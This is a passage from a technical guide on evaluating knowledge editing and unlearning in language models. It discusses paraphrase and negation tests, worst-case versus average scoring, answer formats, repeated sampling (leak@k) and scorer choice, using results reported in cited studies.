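Most of these long-run results come from general tests, which are poor measures of how well a model retains facts close to the edits. RLEdit, for example, stayed stable on GLUE through 30,000 edits. But when Liu and colleagues used it to make 2,000 CounterFact edits in one batch, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept the same top word on only 2.6% of the control queries, and its contrast score fell to 49.2%. RLEdit was designed for sequential edits, so the batch may have disadvantaged it. A fair test would run the neighbourhood controls and GLUE at the same points in the same series of edits.

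## Paraphrased and related questions

Paraphrased and related questions test whether a change has gone far enough, while control questions test whether it has gone too far. Suppose a researcher edits a model with the sentence "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and the model then completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English". The model may have replaced a fact about Darrieux, or it may have only learned to give that response to that wording. Both would produce the same score on the trained wording, however many edits the researcher tests, so telling them apart requires a question that the edit didn't use. Likewise, an unlearned model may stop giving the old answer to the exact questions in the forget set but still give it when a user rephrases them.

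### Which answers should change

A test with related questions needs to state its scope, meaning the kinds of question that the change should affect. Without a stated scope, the same answer can count as a leak or as correct retention. In the invented example below, Ben Cole replaces Ana Ruiz as chief executive of Norvik Foods. The edit replaces her name with his, while unlearning is meant to make the model forget that Ana Ruiz runs the company.

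| Kind of question | Example | Right result after the edit | Right result after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Who is in charge at Norvik Foods? | Ben Cole | Ana Ruiz's name does not appear |
| Reversed | Which company does Ben Cole (or Ana Ruiz) run? | Norvik Foods for Ben Cole | Norvik Foods does not appear for Ana Ruiz |
| One inference away | Where was the chief executive of Norvik Foods born? | Ben Cole's birthplace | Ana Ruiz's birthplace does not appear |
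| Negation | The chief executive of Norvik Foods is not … | anyone except Ben Cole | no sign of knowing who it is |
| Control | Where was Ana Ruiz born? | same as before | same as before |

Rewordings of a question are in scope for every edit and every unlearning request because they test the same fact. De Cao and colleagues already counted them in their equivalence accuracy. Translations and questions that use another name for the subject are also in scope. So are negations, since a model that completes "is" and "is not" with the same name has not learned a fact.

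Whether an edit should change the answers to reversed questions and inferences depends on the edit's purpose. De Cao and colleagues define an edit as leaving every other prediction unchanged. Read literally, this definition would count "Norvik Foods" as damage when the question is which company Ben Cole runs. But an edit meant to bring a model up to date has to change the answers to both kinds of question, or the model will contradict itself. Even then, some closely related questions, such as who ran the company last year, should keep their old answers.

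*The Erasure Illusion* distinguishes two aims of unlearning, and the scope depends on which one applies. If the aim is to remove the knowledge itself, reversed questions and inferences are always in scope. If the aim is to undo the effect of particular documents, they are in scope only where a reference model would get them wrong.

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, want unlearning to extend to related questions. If a model has to forget that Prince William is the son of Prince Charles, it should also fail when a question uses Charles's full name, asks who William's father is, or asks for the birthday of Charles's son. They built forget sets from zsRE with 73 questions that use another name for the subject, 96 reversed questions and 259 questions one inference away. Of the 13 methods they tested, a prompt telling the model to act as if it had never known the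 subject worked best on the questions with other names. The other methods left scores on those questions very high, and existing methods also had great difficulty making models fail the inference questions.

Their example also shows how hard such questions are to write. Charles has two sons, so a model that had forgotten William could correctly answer with Harry's birthday. Reversed questions have the same problem when many subjects share an answer. "Whose mother tongue is English?" has too many correct answers to test the edit about Darrieux.

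The choice of scope can reverse a verdict, as it did for RMU in Peleg and colleagues' experiment on the Challenger disaster.

### Edits that work in one wording

In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inserted up to 500 invented facts, one after another, into each of four models. A typical fact is the age of a person called Donald Rodriguez. They retested all the earlier edits after every ten new ones and also asked the questions in paraphrase. The first column below gives AlphaEdit's average accuracy on earlier edits in the original wording. The second gives how much accuracy changed when the questions were paraphrased, and the third gives that loss as a fraction of the first figure, assuming both cover the same questions.

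| Model | Original wording | Change in paraphrase | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 97.9% | −93.0 points | 95% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 88.5% | −55.9 points | 63% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73.3% | −16.1 points | 22% |
| Llama-3 8B | 27.5% | −5.3 points | 19% |

On DeepSeek-R1, AlphaEdit is nearly perfect when tested with the original wording but gets about one paraphrase in twenty right. The edited facts are random, so the model could not have learned them elsewhere, and the edits must have tied them to particular sentences.

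Interpreting the loss in points requires the original accuracy, given in the first column. WISE loses almost no accuracy under paraphrase on any of the four models, but its accuracy on the original wording was already below 4%. Dividing the loss by the original accuracy helps with moderate scores such as Llama-3's, where a loss of 5.3 points is about a fifth of the original accuracy. Neither the absolute nor the relative loss is very informative for a method that starts near zero.

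A second set of questions in ForgetBench covers relations between simulated users of a social network. AlphaEdit's loss on DeepSeek-R1 fell from 78.4% to 32.7 points on these questions. Gu and colleagues suggest that connected facts give the model more than one way to reach an answer. But these questions are also multiple choice, so a model that has lost the fact can still guess, and guessing would reduce the loss too.

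### Unlearned answers that come back

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, an early test of unlearned models, Doshi and Stickland (2024) reported some very large rises in accuracy when they varied the questions. They applied RMU and LLMU (a form of gradient ascent with a penalty for changes on other text) to two models. They then turned WMDP questions into poems, added filler text, replaced technical terms, translated the questions, or put five answered questions on another subject in front of them. For each unlearned model, they report the variation that gave the highest accuracy.

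The last column below is derived from their figures. Overall accuracy is the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those answers, so dividing overall accuracy by the accuracy on answered questions gives the share answered. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Best variation | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
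| Biology | Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 (Hindi) | 5 → 77 |
| Biology | Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 (five maths examples) | 36 → 70 |
| Biology | Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 (Bengali) | 27 → 76 |
| Biology | Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 (Hindi) | 37 → 91 |
| Cybersecurity | Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 46.6 | 1.0 | 17.8 (Farsi) | 2 → 38 |

The first and last rows show the more than tenfold rises the paper is known for. The ratios are large mainly because the starting scores are so low. A score of 3% on four-option questions is far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model scored that low because it left 95% of the questions unanswered. It was right on 59% of those it did answer. After translation into Hindi, it answered 77% of the questions and was right on 49% of those. The translation made the model answer more often but did not make its answers more accurate.

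A fairer comparison counts the unanswered questions in both versions as guesses. The English score is then 3.0 + 0.25 × 95, or about 27%, and the Hindi score is about 43%. That is a substantial leak, more than a third of the way back to the original 71%, but far less than a twelvefold rise. Most of the increase with RMU looks like guessing, because the answers under the best variation were right only 30% to 32% of the time on biology.

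Doshi and Stickland give no scores for the original models on the varied questions. An original model would probably do worse in Hindi than in English, and if so, these figures understate the share of its Hindi ability that the unlearned model kept. Taking the best of many variations has the opposite effect, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a little too high.

Translation was the most effective variation in four of these five cases, so testing only in English can miss knowledge the model still has. A request to remove a fact covers every language. A multilingual test needs the original model's score in each language, because a wrong answer in Farsi is not evidence of forgetting if the model could never answer in Farsi. It also needs translated control questions to show whether the damage spreads across languages.

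*Towards Robust Evaluation of Unlearning in LLMs via Data Transformations* (Joshi, Saha and colleagues, 2024) turns the facts about invented authors in TOFU's questions into multiple-choice questions, sentences with the last words missing, analogies, odd-one-out puzzles and reading-comprehension questions. An analogy gives one author's name and birthplace, then another author's name, and asks for the missing place. The models had learned and unlearned the facts only as ordinary questions and answers.

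With Llama-2-7B and gradient difference, the unlearned model scored far below the fine-tuned model on the ordinary questions, which suggested successful forgetting. On the incomplete sentences, it scored much closer to the fine-tuned model and well above the original Llama-2, which had never been trained on data about the authors. The pattern was similar with gradient ascent and a third method, and with the smaller Phi-1.5.

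The comprehension questions test for a different fault by putting the answer in the prompt, so the model only has to read it. Joshi and colleagues found that unlearning lowered scores on these questions too, even on questions about authors the model was supposed to retain. A model that can no longer repeat a fact from its prompt has lost some reading ability or learned to suppress certain answers, neither of which is the same as forgetting.

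### When rewording lowers the score

Rewording does not always bring answers back. Wang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on the 200 TOFU questions about ten authors, in the training wording and in TOFU's own paraphrases. These are the average probabilities of the old answer, in percent:

| Model | Training wording | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 14.6 | 12.3 |
| Instruction to act as if it had forgotten | 90.2 | 64.2 |
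| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 |
| PerMU | 39.0 | 31.6 |

(PerMU is the paper's own method. It adds noise to the most sensitive words of a question and trains the model towards the less informed answers that result.)

Every score is lower in paraphrase because any other wording loses the advantage that fine-tuning gave the exact training sentences. The drop doesn't mean that the methods forget paraphrases better than the original questions. An instruction in the prompt (second row) leaves the weights unchanged, and its score still falls by 26 points.

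Comparing each method with the reference model within the paraphrase column shows how much knowledge remains. Gradient ascent is 48 points above the reference model, so most of the knowledge is still there. But the gap is larger, at 69 points, on questions in their training wording. Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning methods fail to generalise to implicit knowledge, but the older methods had hardly forgotten the original questions either, which is a more basic failure.

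### Negated questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether edits respect the word "not". They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100 with each of nine methods, all of which change the weights at the position of the subject's name. In one run they used affirmative sentences, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English". In another they negated them, so that the edit said her mother tongue is *not* English. They then tested each model with affirmative and negated prompts and counted how often it produced "English" or the corresponding word. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent:

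| Question set | Edit "is", prompt "is" | Edit "is", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is not" | Edit "is not", prompt "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

High scores are desirable in the first and third columns and undesirable in the second and fourth. On CounterFact, an edit stating that Darrieux's mother tongue is not English would lead the model to answer "English" about four times in five.

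One explanation is that the model reads from left to right, so it processes the name "Darrieux" before it reaches "is" or "is not", and its internal state at the name is identical in both sentences. These methods attach the new output to that state. The negation can affect only the calculation of what to attach, and both versions of the edit target the word "English".

The fourth column is stronger evidence than the second. CounterFact's new answers start out improbable, so an unedited model would seldom complete the affirmative sentence with "English", and the edit must have caused most of the 81.5%. The second column is harder to interpret because the main results include no unedited models. A model that tends to ignore "not", whether edited or unedited, would complete a negated sentence with whatever it associates with the subject. A fair baseline is how often the unedited model completes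 "is not" with the old answer, "French".

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse on all four question sets, but Wiki-Counterfact is an exception. After an affirmative edit to Llama-3, all nine methods gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of its negated prompts, though they still failed often in the fourth column.

They also asked the edited models to judge whether the new fact, written as a statement, was true or false. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT produced the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact edits, but the model called the statement true only 37.3% of the time, less than the 50% that random answers would give. Since every statement in this test should be true after the edit, a model that tends to answer "true" would score well whether or not it had learned the fact. Adding an equal number of false statements would remove that advantage.

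### The average and the worst case

An evaluator who asks several paraphrases of each question can report the average or the worst case. For unlearning, the average is the share of all answers that reveal the old fact, and the worst case is the share of facts that the model reveals in response to at least one paraphrase.

Suppose a model has unlearned a set of facts, but each of ten paraphrases of a fact still leaks it 5% of the time, independently of the others. The average leak rate is 5%, which is the chance that a user who asks once gets the fact. The worst-case score, which counts a fact as leaked if any paraphrase leaks it, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is the chance that a user who tries all ten wordings gets the fact.

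Real paraphrases are not independent, because they share a subject, most of their words and the same stored fact. If the model still has the fact, many wordings will draw it out, and if the fact is gone, all of them will fail. The same average can therefore go with very different worst cases:

| How the leaks fall | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 5 facts leak in all ten wordings | 5% | 5% |
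| Each wording leaks independently | 5% | 40% |
| 50 facts leak in one wording each | 5% | 50% |

In general, the worst case lies between the average and the average times the number of wordings. Reporting both the worst case and the average shows whether a model still recalls a few facts under most wordings or many facts under only a few wordings each.

Scoring by the worst case suits a removal request, because one successful wording is enough to expose the fact. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, did this for 100 questions on five less prominent historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. They used several language models to write 15 paraphrases of each question. They asked each paraphrase alone and again after three answered control questions, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every time. Compared with asking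 once, this raised accuracy on the forget set by up to 43% for unlearned models and by 31% for the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, before any unlearning. More attempts produce more correct answers from any model, so only a rise beyond the original model's suggests that asking once overstated the forgetting.

The number of attempts matters for the same reason. If each attempt independently leaks the answer 5% of the time, the worst case is 79% with 30 attempts, compared with 40% with ten. Worst-case scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of wordings. The problem is worse when answers are easy to guess. Singh and colleagues point out that many TOFU questions have yes-or-no answers, which a model gets right half the time without knowing anything. Ten independent guesses would include a right one 99.9% of the time. They therefore chose questions whose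 answers are names, dates and places.

For control questions, they use the average. *Learning What to Forget* does the same, on the grounds that a paraphrase can push a model towards another valid wording of the answer, which would make a worst-case score too pessimistic. The difference in scoring rules alone has a large effect. That paper's Llama-3.1-8B model learned TOFU's forget and retain sets in the same fine-tuning, yet before unlearning it scores 99.5% on the forget set by the worst case and 67.8% on the retain set by the average. Each score is therefore comparable only with its own starting value.

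The same experiments show how little the training wording can reveal. The paper also reports extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word once it has been given the shortest sufficient beginning. These are results for 400 forget-set questions:

| Method | Extraction strength, training wording | Worst case over paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.979 | 99.5% |
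| NPO | 0.129 | 51.7% |
| Gradient difference | 0.096 | 60.0% |
| RMU | 0.033 | 12.8% |
| ATWU | 0.033 | 4.8% |
| JensUn | 0.033 | 2.0% |

(ATWU, the paper's own method, concentrates the unlearning on the words that carry the fact. JensUn, from Singh and colleagues, trains the model to answer "No idea".)

Gradient difference has removed about 90% of the original memorisation as measured by extraction strength, but the model still reveals 60% of the facts in some wording. The last three methods tie on extraction strength but differ sixfold in the share of facts revealed. The contrast is partly due to scoring, because extraction strength requires exact words while a judging model accepts any correct phrasing.

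Errors by the judging model also add up in a worst-case score. The judge in *Learning What to Forget* wrongly marked eight of 440 sampled answers as correct. If errors occurred at random at this rate (1.8%), 20 attempts per fact would produce at least one false leak for about 31% of facts. JensUn's score of 2.0% shows that the errors aren't random, probably because a plain refusal is easy to mark. Judging errors are a greater risk with methods that leave the model writing plausible wrong answers.

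For an edit, the strict score requires the model to give the new answer in every wording. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 95% chance of success, the edit would pass all ten only about 60% of the time.

### Faulty paraphrases

A poor paraphrase can make a model seem to remember a fact it has forgotten. For example, TOFU includes a question about which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. The paraphrase "What attracted Carmen Montenegro to historical fiction?" contains the answer, so a model that repeats "historical fiction" will seem to remember it. "What kind of books do novelists like Carmen Montenegro write?" is about novelists in general, so a model can list several genres and happen to include the right one. Worst-case scoring is especially sensitive to such errors, because one faulty wording out of ten is enough to mark the fact as known.

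Running each paraphrase on the original model and on a reference model exposes most of these faults:

| Original model | Reference model | What it means for the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | It works, and a right answer after unlearning is a leak. |
| right | right | It gives the answer away or makes it easy to guess. |
| wrong | wrong | It does not reach the fact, so a wrong answer later is no sign of forgetting. |
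| wrong | right | The question is probably ambiguous, or the result is chance. |

An evaluator can find paraphrases that give away a knowledge edit's new answer by testing them on the unedited model alone. If that model already replies "English" to a paraphrase about Darrieux's mother tongue, the paraphrase cannot show that the edit worked. The evaluator should discard such paraphrases before testing the edited model, because choosing them afterwards makes it easy to drop those with unfavorable results.

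A reference model is rarely available for facts from a model's original training. A simple substitute is to ask the same question with the subject's name replaced by an invented one. If the model still gives the old answer, that answer comes from the question's wording or a good guess, since the model cannot have learned anything about a person who doesn't exist.

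## Prompt format, answer format and scoring

Besides wording each question, an evaluator has to decide whether the model picks an answer from a list or writes its own, what text comes before the question, how many answers to collect, and how to mark them. Any of these choices can change the measured forget rate and retention for the same model.

Suppose that, in the invented example of Norvik Foods, unlearning lowers the probability of "Ana Ruiz" as the answer to who runs the company from 0.70 to 0.01. In free text, the model now nearly always gives some other answer, so the fact looks forgotten. But if the evaluator compares her name with three others that have probabilities of 0.001 each, Ana Ruiz still ranks first. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it because the right answer only has to be more probable than the other options on the list. Conversely, unlearning may stop the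 model from replying with a letter, and it then fails multiple-choice questions about facts it could still write out.

The table gives the usual direction of each effect, provided the model answers in the same format before and after the change.

| Choice | Forget rate | Retention | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options instead of free text | lower | higher | the right answer has few rivals |
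| A format that the change has disrupted | higher | lower | the model has the fact but no longer replies in the required form |
| Context that names the old answer | lower | varies | the model can copy from the prompt |
| Any right answer among many samples | lower | higher | a rare answer gets many chances to appear |
| String match in a long output | lower | higher | the right words turn up by accident |
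| Exact match | higher | lower | correct answers in other words count as wrong |

### Four question types about the same claims

In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested unlearning on 170 claims from 76 computer science papers in a text collection used to train the OLMo models. Each claim had up to eight questions of four types: multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank, and assertion and reason, in which the model judges two statements and decides whether one explains the other. They split the questions into two sets of 536 about the same claims, so they could unlearn with one set and test on both.

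These are the error rates of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in percent, after gradient difference on the first set. One retain set covers claims from papers that the targeted papers cite, and the other covers background information in the targeted papers.

| Question type | Used in unlearning | Unused, same claims | Retain: cited papers | Retain: same papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15.2 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
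| True or false | 67.3 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 11.1 |
| Fill in the blank | 38.6 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 81.8 |
| Assertion and reason | 50.6 | 17.6 | 32.8 | 61.8 |
| All types | 41.8 | 11.4 | 15.8 | 28.0 |
| All types, before unlearning | 5.8 | 10.8 | 9.3 | 16.5 |

After unlearning, the error rate is 41.8% on the questions used in unlearning and 11.4% on the unused ones. The second figure is about the same as the error rate before unlearning. These totals imply a forget rate between 38% and 44% on the used questions and between 1% and 13% on the unused ones. The model has mostly learned to answer particular questions incorrectly and still retains the claims behind them.

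The result for true-or-false questions is worse than guessing, which would give 50% errors. In the paper's sample questions, each claim has one true and one false statement. If the true statements went into the first set, a model that had simply learned to reply "False" would fail that set and get the unused set right, as happened here. Unlearning with the second set reversed the pattern, with 49.5% errors on that set's true-or-false questions and 1.0% on those in the first set.

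Paul and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions resist unlearning because they require deeper understanding. A simpler explanation is that the correct letter varies between questions, so the model cannot fail them all by avoiding one reply.

On assertion-and-reason questions, a lost skill can look like a lost fact. The unlearned model had a higher error rate on the questions it should have retained from the same papers (61.8%) than on the questions it should have forgotten (50.6%). The paper doesn't break down the original model's errors by question type, so some of these errors may predate unlearning. But the original model made only 69 errors on this whole retain set, so its error rate on the 152 assertion-and-reason questions was at most 45%. Paul and colleagues often saw the unlearned model judge both statements correctly and then deny that one explained the other, an error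 that a forget rate would count as a forgotten claim.

Each fill-in-the-blank question has two possible answers printed next to the blank, which makes it easier than an ordinary fill-in-the-blank question. The 81.8% error rate on one retain set is based on only 11 questions.

Forgetting did spread to the unused questions in some other experiments. On medical claims, NPO with training on retained questions lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 71.9% to 26.7% on the used questions and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the unused ones. Its MMLU score also fell, from 64.8% to 47.3%, so general damage may account for much of the spread.

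Two smaller tests were used to check whether the effect depends on the answer format. Across all 24 orders of the options in ten multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 47.5% after unlearning, so a new preference for one letter cannot explain the loss. On 50 open-ended questions, the target answers became less probable, but the test had no control answers, so other text may also have become less probable.

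### Answers that the options give away

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They also gave three language models the options without the questions. The models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions (32%) correctly.

O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and used the remaining 868 to test models they had trained from scratch. They trained one model on all the training data and the others on data from which filters had removed documents related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered data therefore resemble reference models for unlearning this material. The figures are accuracy in percent.

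| Training data | All questions | Answerable from options | Remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weaker filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

Removing the 405 questions lowers every score by 5 to 10 points and narrows the gap between the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from 12.9 to 8.5 points. After the correction for guessing, however, the strong filter removes 46% of the knowledge measured on the full set and 47% of that measured on the remaining questions. The shortcuts therefore inflate both models' measured knowledge but hardly change the relative loss.

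The removed questions did measure some knowledge of biology, so dropping them removes some valid evidence along with the shortcuts. The strong filter lowered accuracy on them by 24 points, which would not happen if option length were all that mattered. A virologist who saw only the options could often pick out the one true statement, and so could a language model with the same knowledge.

The score to expect after successful unlearning also may not be 25%, because the filtered models, which were trained with little of this material, still got about 40% of the full set right. *SHRED* (2026) searched the texts supplied for unlearning for long keywords from the correct answers. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method that removed exactly what those texts had taught would therefore leave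 the model able to answer many of the questions.

Evaluators can remove the help that a list of options gives by scoring each option separately. The prompt contains only the question, and the option whose text has the highest average log probability per token counts as the model's answer. On 1,076 questions suited to this format, the filtered models scored about at chance, though they stayed above chance on multiple choice.

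### Losing the fact or the answer format

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of scoring multiple-choice questions in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using Zephyr-7B before and after unlearning with RMU or NPO. For each question, they searched for the shortest added text that would make the model answer correctly, and counted a success if that text was short enough.

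- If the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, unlearning lowered the success rate slightly.
- If the right letter had to be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, the success rate fell sharply.
- If the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate on biology and cybersecurity, while NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

The difference between the two letter tests suggests that the unlearned models still ranked the right letter first but had become less likely to reply with a letter at all. The standard WMDP score compares only the four letters, so it would not reflect this change. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting the results for every format side by side.

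A chance-level score can also look like clean forgetting when the model's output is broken. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Zephyr model unlearned with NPO got 26% of the four-option WMDP biology questions right. When given a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and in free text it wrote gibberish. The extra option shows that a model is avoiding the other four, but not why.

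Examples in the prompt can restore a lost answer format, as five maths examples did for an RMU model in Doshi and Stickland's tests.

Chat templates can have similar effects. Chat models are trained with special markers around the user's message, and a change made using plain text may not carry over to a prompt with these markers. That would lower target accuracy after an edit and the forget rate after unlearning. A model with no chat training may also answer badly inside a template, even if it can answer the same question in plain text. Running the original model in both formats would give a baseline for each.

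### Context that brings the old answer back

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed text about the old answer before questions on edited facts. The text was a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, or a question that named it, such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer without this text but goes back to the old one with it. The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-3-8B-Instruct went back to the old answer on facts from CounterFact.

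| Method | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5 | 30.7 | 29.1 |
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

Without the added context, all four methods had an efficacy score of 100%.

These percentages cover only the test cases that Xie and colleagues kept, in which the context had already brought the old answer back in a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND. The context also names the old answer, so the model may be copying it. A control for copying would use the same kind of text about a different wrong answer. If a model edited from "French" to "English" says "German" after a summary about German as often as it says "French" after one about French, the test gives no evidence that the old fact still influences the model.

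Models can also answer from context without having learned a fact. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer before each question, their models did well on questions about material that had been filtered out of the training data. Answers taken from the prompt in this way should not lower a forget rate.

### One answer or many

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, so each question gets one fixed answer. Deployed models usually sample, and an answer with a low probability can then appear if a user asks repeatedly. Reisizadeh and colleagues measure this with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k samples. With right-or-wrong marking, this is the chance that at least one of the k answers reveals the fact. If each sample reveals it with probability p,

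leak@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model gives the original answer with probability p = 0.02 per sample, the chance that at least one of k = 50 independent samples contains it is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. A greedy test would normally produce another answer and count the fact as forgotten.

To estimate leak@k for a question, they draw n = 200 answers, count the c that leak, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

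where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The result is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one leak. With four leaks in 200 and k = 50, it is 69%. Putting the observed rate of 2% straight into the simpler formula gives 64%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

The sampling settings matter as much as k. Top-p sampling limits each step to the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of p. With top-p at 0.2, often only one token is left, and leakage on TOFU hardly rose with more samples, even at a high temperature. The results below show leak@k in percent for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct without a top-p limit. A second model judged whether each answer implies the correct one.

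| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 |
| Reference model | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.1 | 57.0 | 83.5 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |

(RULE, the paper's own method, collects leaked answers and adds them to the forget set for further unlearning.)

The 74.5% for NPO is weaker evidence of a leak than it appears, because a model that never learned the facts scores 62.2%. Many TOFU questions are easy to guess in 128 attempts. Similarly, on a news question about the number of the bus route that would replace route 666, the reference model gave the right number, 669, in one of its 64 answers, although it had not seen the article.

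Evaluators should therefore subtract the reference model's rate, measured with the same questions, number of samples, decoding settings and scorer. After this subtraction, repeated sampling still reveals retained knowledge, but far less than the raw score suggests. NPO's remaining excess is 3.7 points with one sample and 12.3 with 128. This means NPO has removed 69% of the original model's excess over the reference model when measured with one sample, and 53% when measured with 128.

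Subtraction is uninformative when k is so large that both models reveal nearly everything. If the rates per sample are 2% and 1%, the gap is 24 points at k = 50 but less than one point at k = 500. A large negative difference is also a warning sign. RULE's 4.1% is 58 points below the reference model. This is over-forgetting by the standard of a model that never saw the data, although Reisizadeh and colleagues count it as a success.

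For retained questions, the score is the average over all 200 samples. Taking the best of k samples would hide damage, because a model that has become unreliable can still answer correctly in one of them.

### Choosing a scorer

Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, scored the same edits in three ways. They made CounterFact edits to GPT-J in batches of 16 with MEMIT, with LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights), and by placing the new facts in the prompt. The scores are percentages averaged over all the test questions, including controls.

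| Scoring | Unedited | MEMIT | LoRA | Facts in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching tokens, one at a time | 9.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 39.1 |
| New answer against old answer | 61.4 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 79.4 |
| String match in 20 generated tokens | 20.0 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 51.1 |

MEMIT ranks first when the evaluator compares two probabilities and last when the evaluator counts matching tokens. On RippleEdits, which tests the consequences of an edit, even whether editing appears to help depends on the scoring method. The unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% by string match, above all four editing methods that Pohl and colleagues tried, but 35.3% by matching tokens, below all of them.

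String matching makes more false matches as the output gets longer, according to a manual check of 200 sets of answers. Missed correct answers were fairly rare once the output had at least ten tokens. In one false match, the prompt asked where the politician Alcide De Gasperi had worked. The model answered with the Italian Parliament, then described his life and eventually mentioned that he was born in Rome. The scorer found "Rome" and marked the answer correct. Stopping generation soon after the first answer avoids many false matches.

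ROUGE can give a high score to a full sentence with the wrong fact, so Reisizadeh and colleagues use it only for short keyword answers, as in MUSE. For TOFU's full-sentence answers, they use a language model as judge and an entailment model, which checks whether the reply implies the correct answer. The two methods gave similar patterns, but they could share the same errors, so people should still check a sample of the scores.

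On WMDP, a judge is added because a model can pick the wrong letter but still reveal the right answer in its explanation, so counting only letters would overstate the forget rate.

### Separating knowledge from the effect of the format

When a new format raises an unlearned model's score, the increase may come from knowledge that the old format missed or from an easier test. A difference-in-differences test separates the two by making the same change of format with a reference model. Here is an invented example:

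| Model | Old format | New format | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Reference model | 8% | 26% | 18 points |

The reference model has no knowledge of the targets, so its 18-point rise must come from the format. The unlearned model rose by 20 points, and only the extra 2 points suggest retained knowledge that the old format had missed. The unlearned model already scored 2 points higher than the reference model in the old format, so it scores 4 points higher in the new one.

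The method assumes that the format would have helped both models equally if neither had the knowledge. This assumption is less safe when their starting scores differ widely or when either score is near 0% or 100%. In the example, the unlearned model's score tripled and the reference model's rose slightly more than threefold, so the two-point difference between their gains disappears when they are compared as ratios. That difference is too small to support a claim of hidden knowledge.

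O'Brien and colleagues ran a test of this kind to check whether their filtered models had scored badly because they lacked practice with multiple choice. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about 2 points on the harder WMDP questions, so lack of practice did not explain the gap between them.

Practice can have a larger effect on other tests. Feng and colleagues trained Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and its accuracy rose substantially on questions about invented authors it had never seen. An unlearned model that improves after such practice may therefore not have recovered any of the unlearned knowledge.

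The same calculation works for control questions, with the original model as the comparison. Suppose a new format lowers control accuracy from 80% to 60% in the changed model and from 82% to 70% in the original. The format accounts for 12 of the 20 points the changed model lost, and the other 8 are damage that did not show up under the old format.

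## Combining the numbers, comparing methods and sampling error

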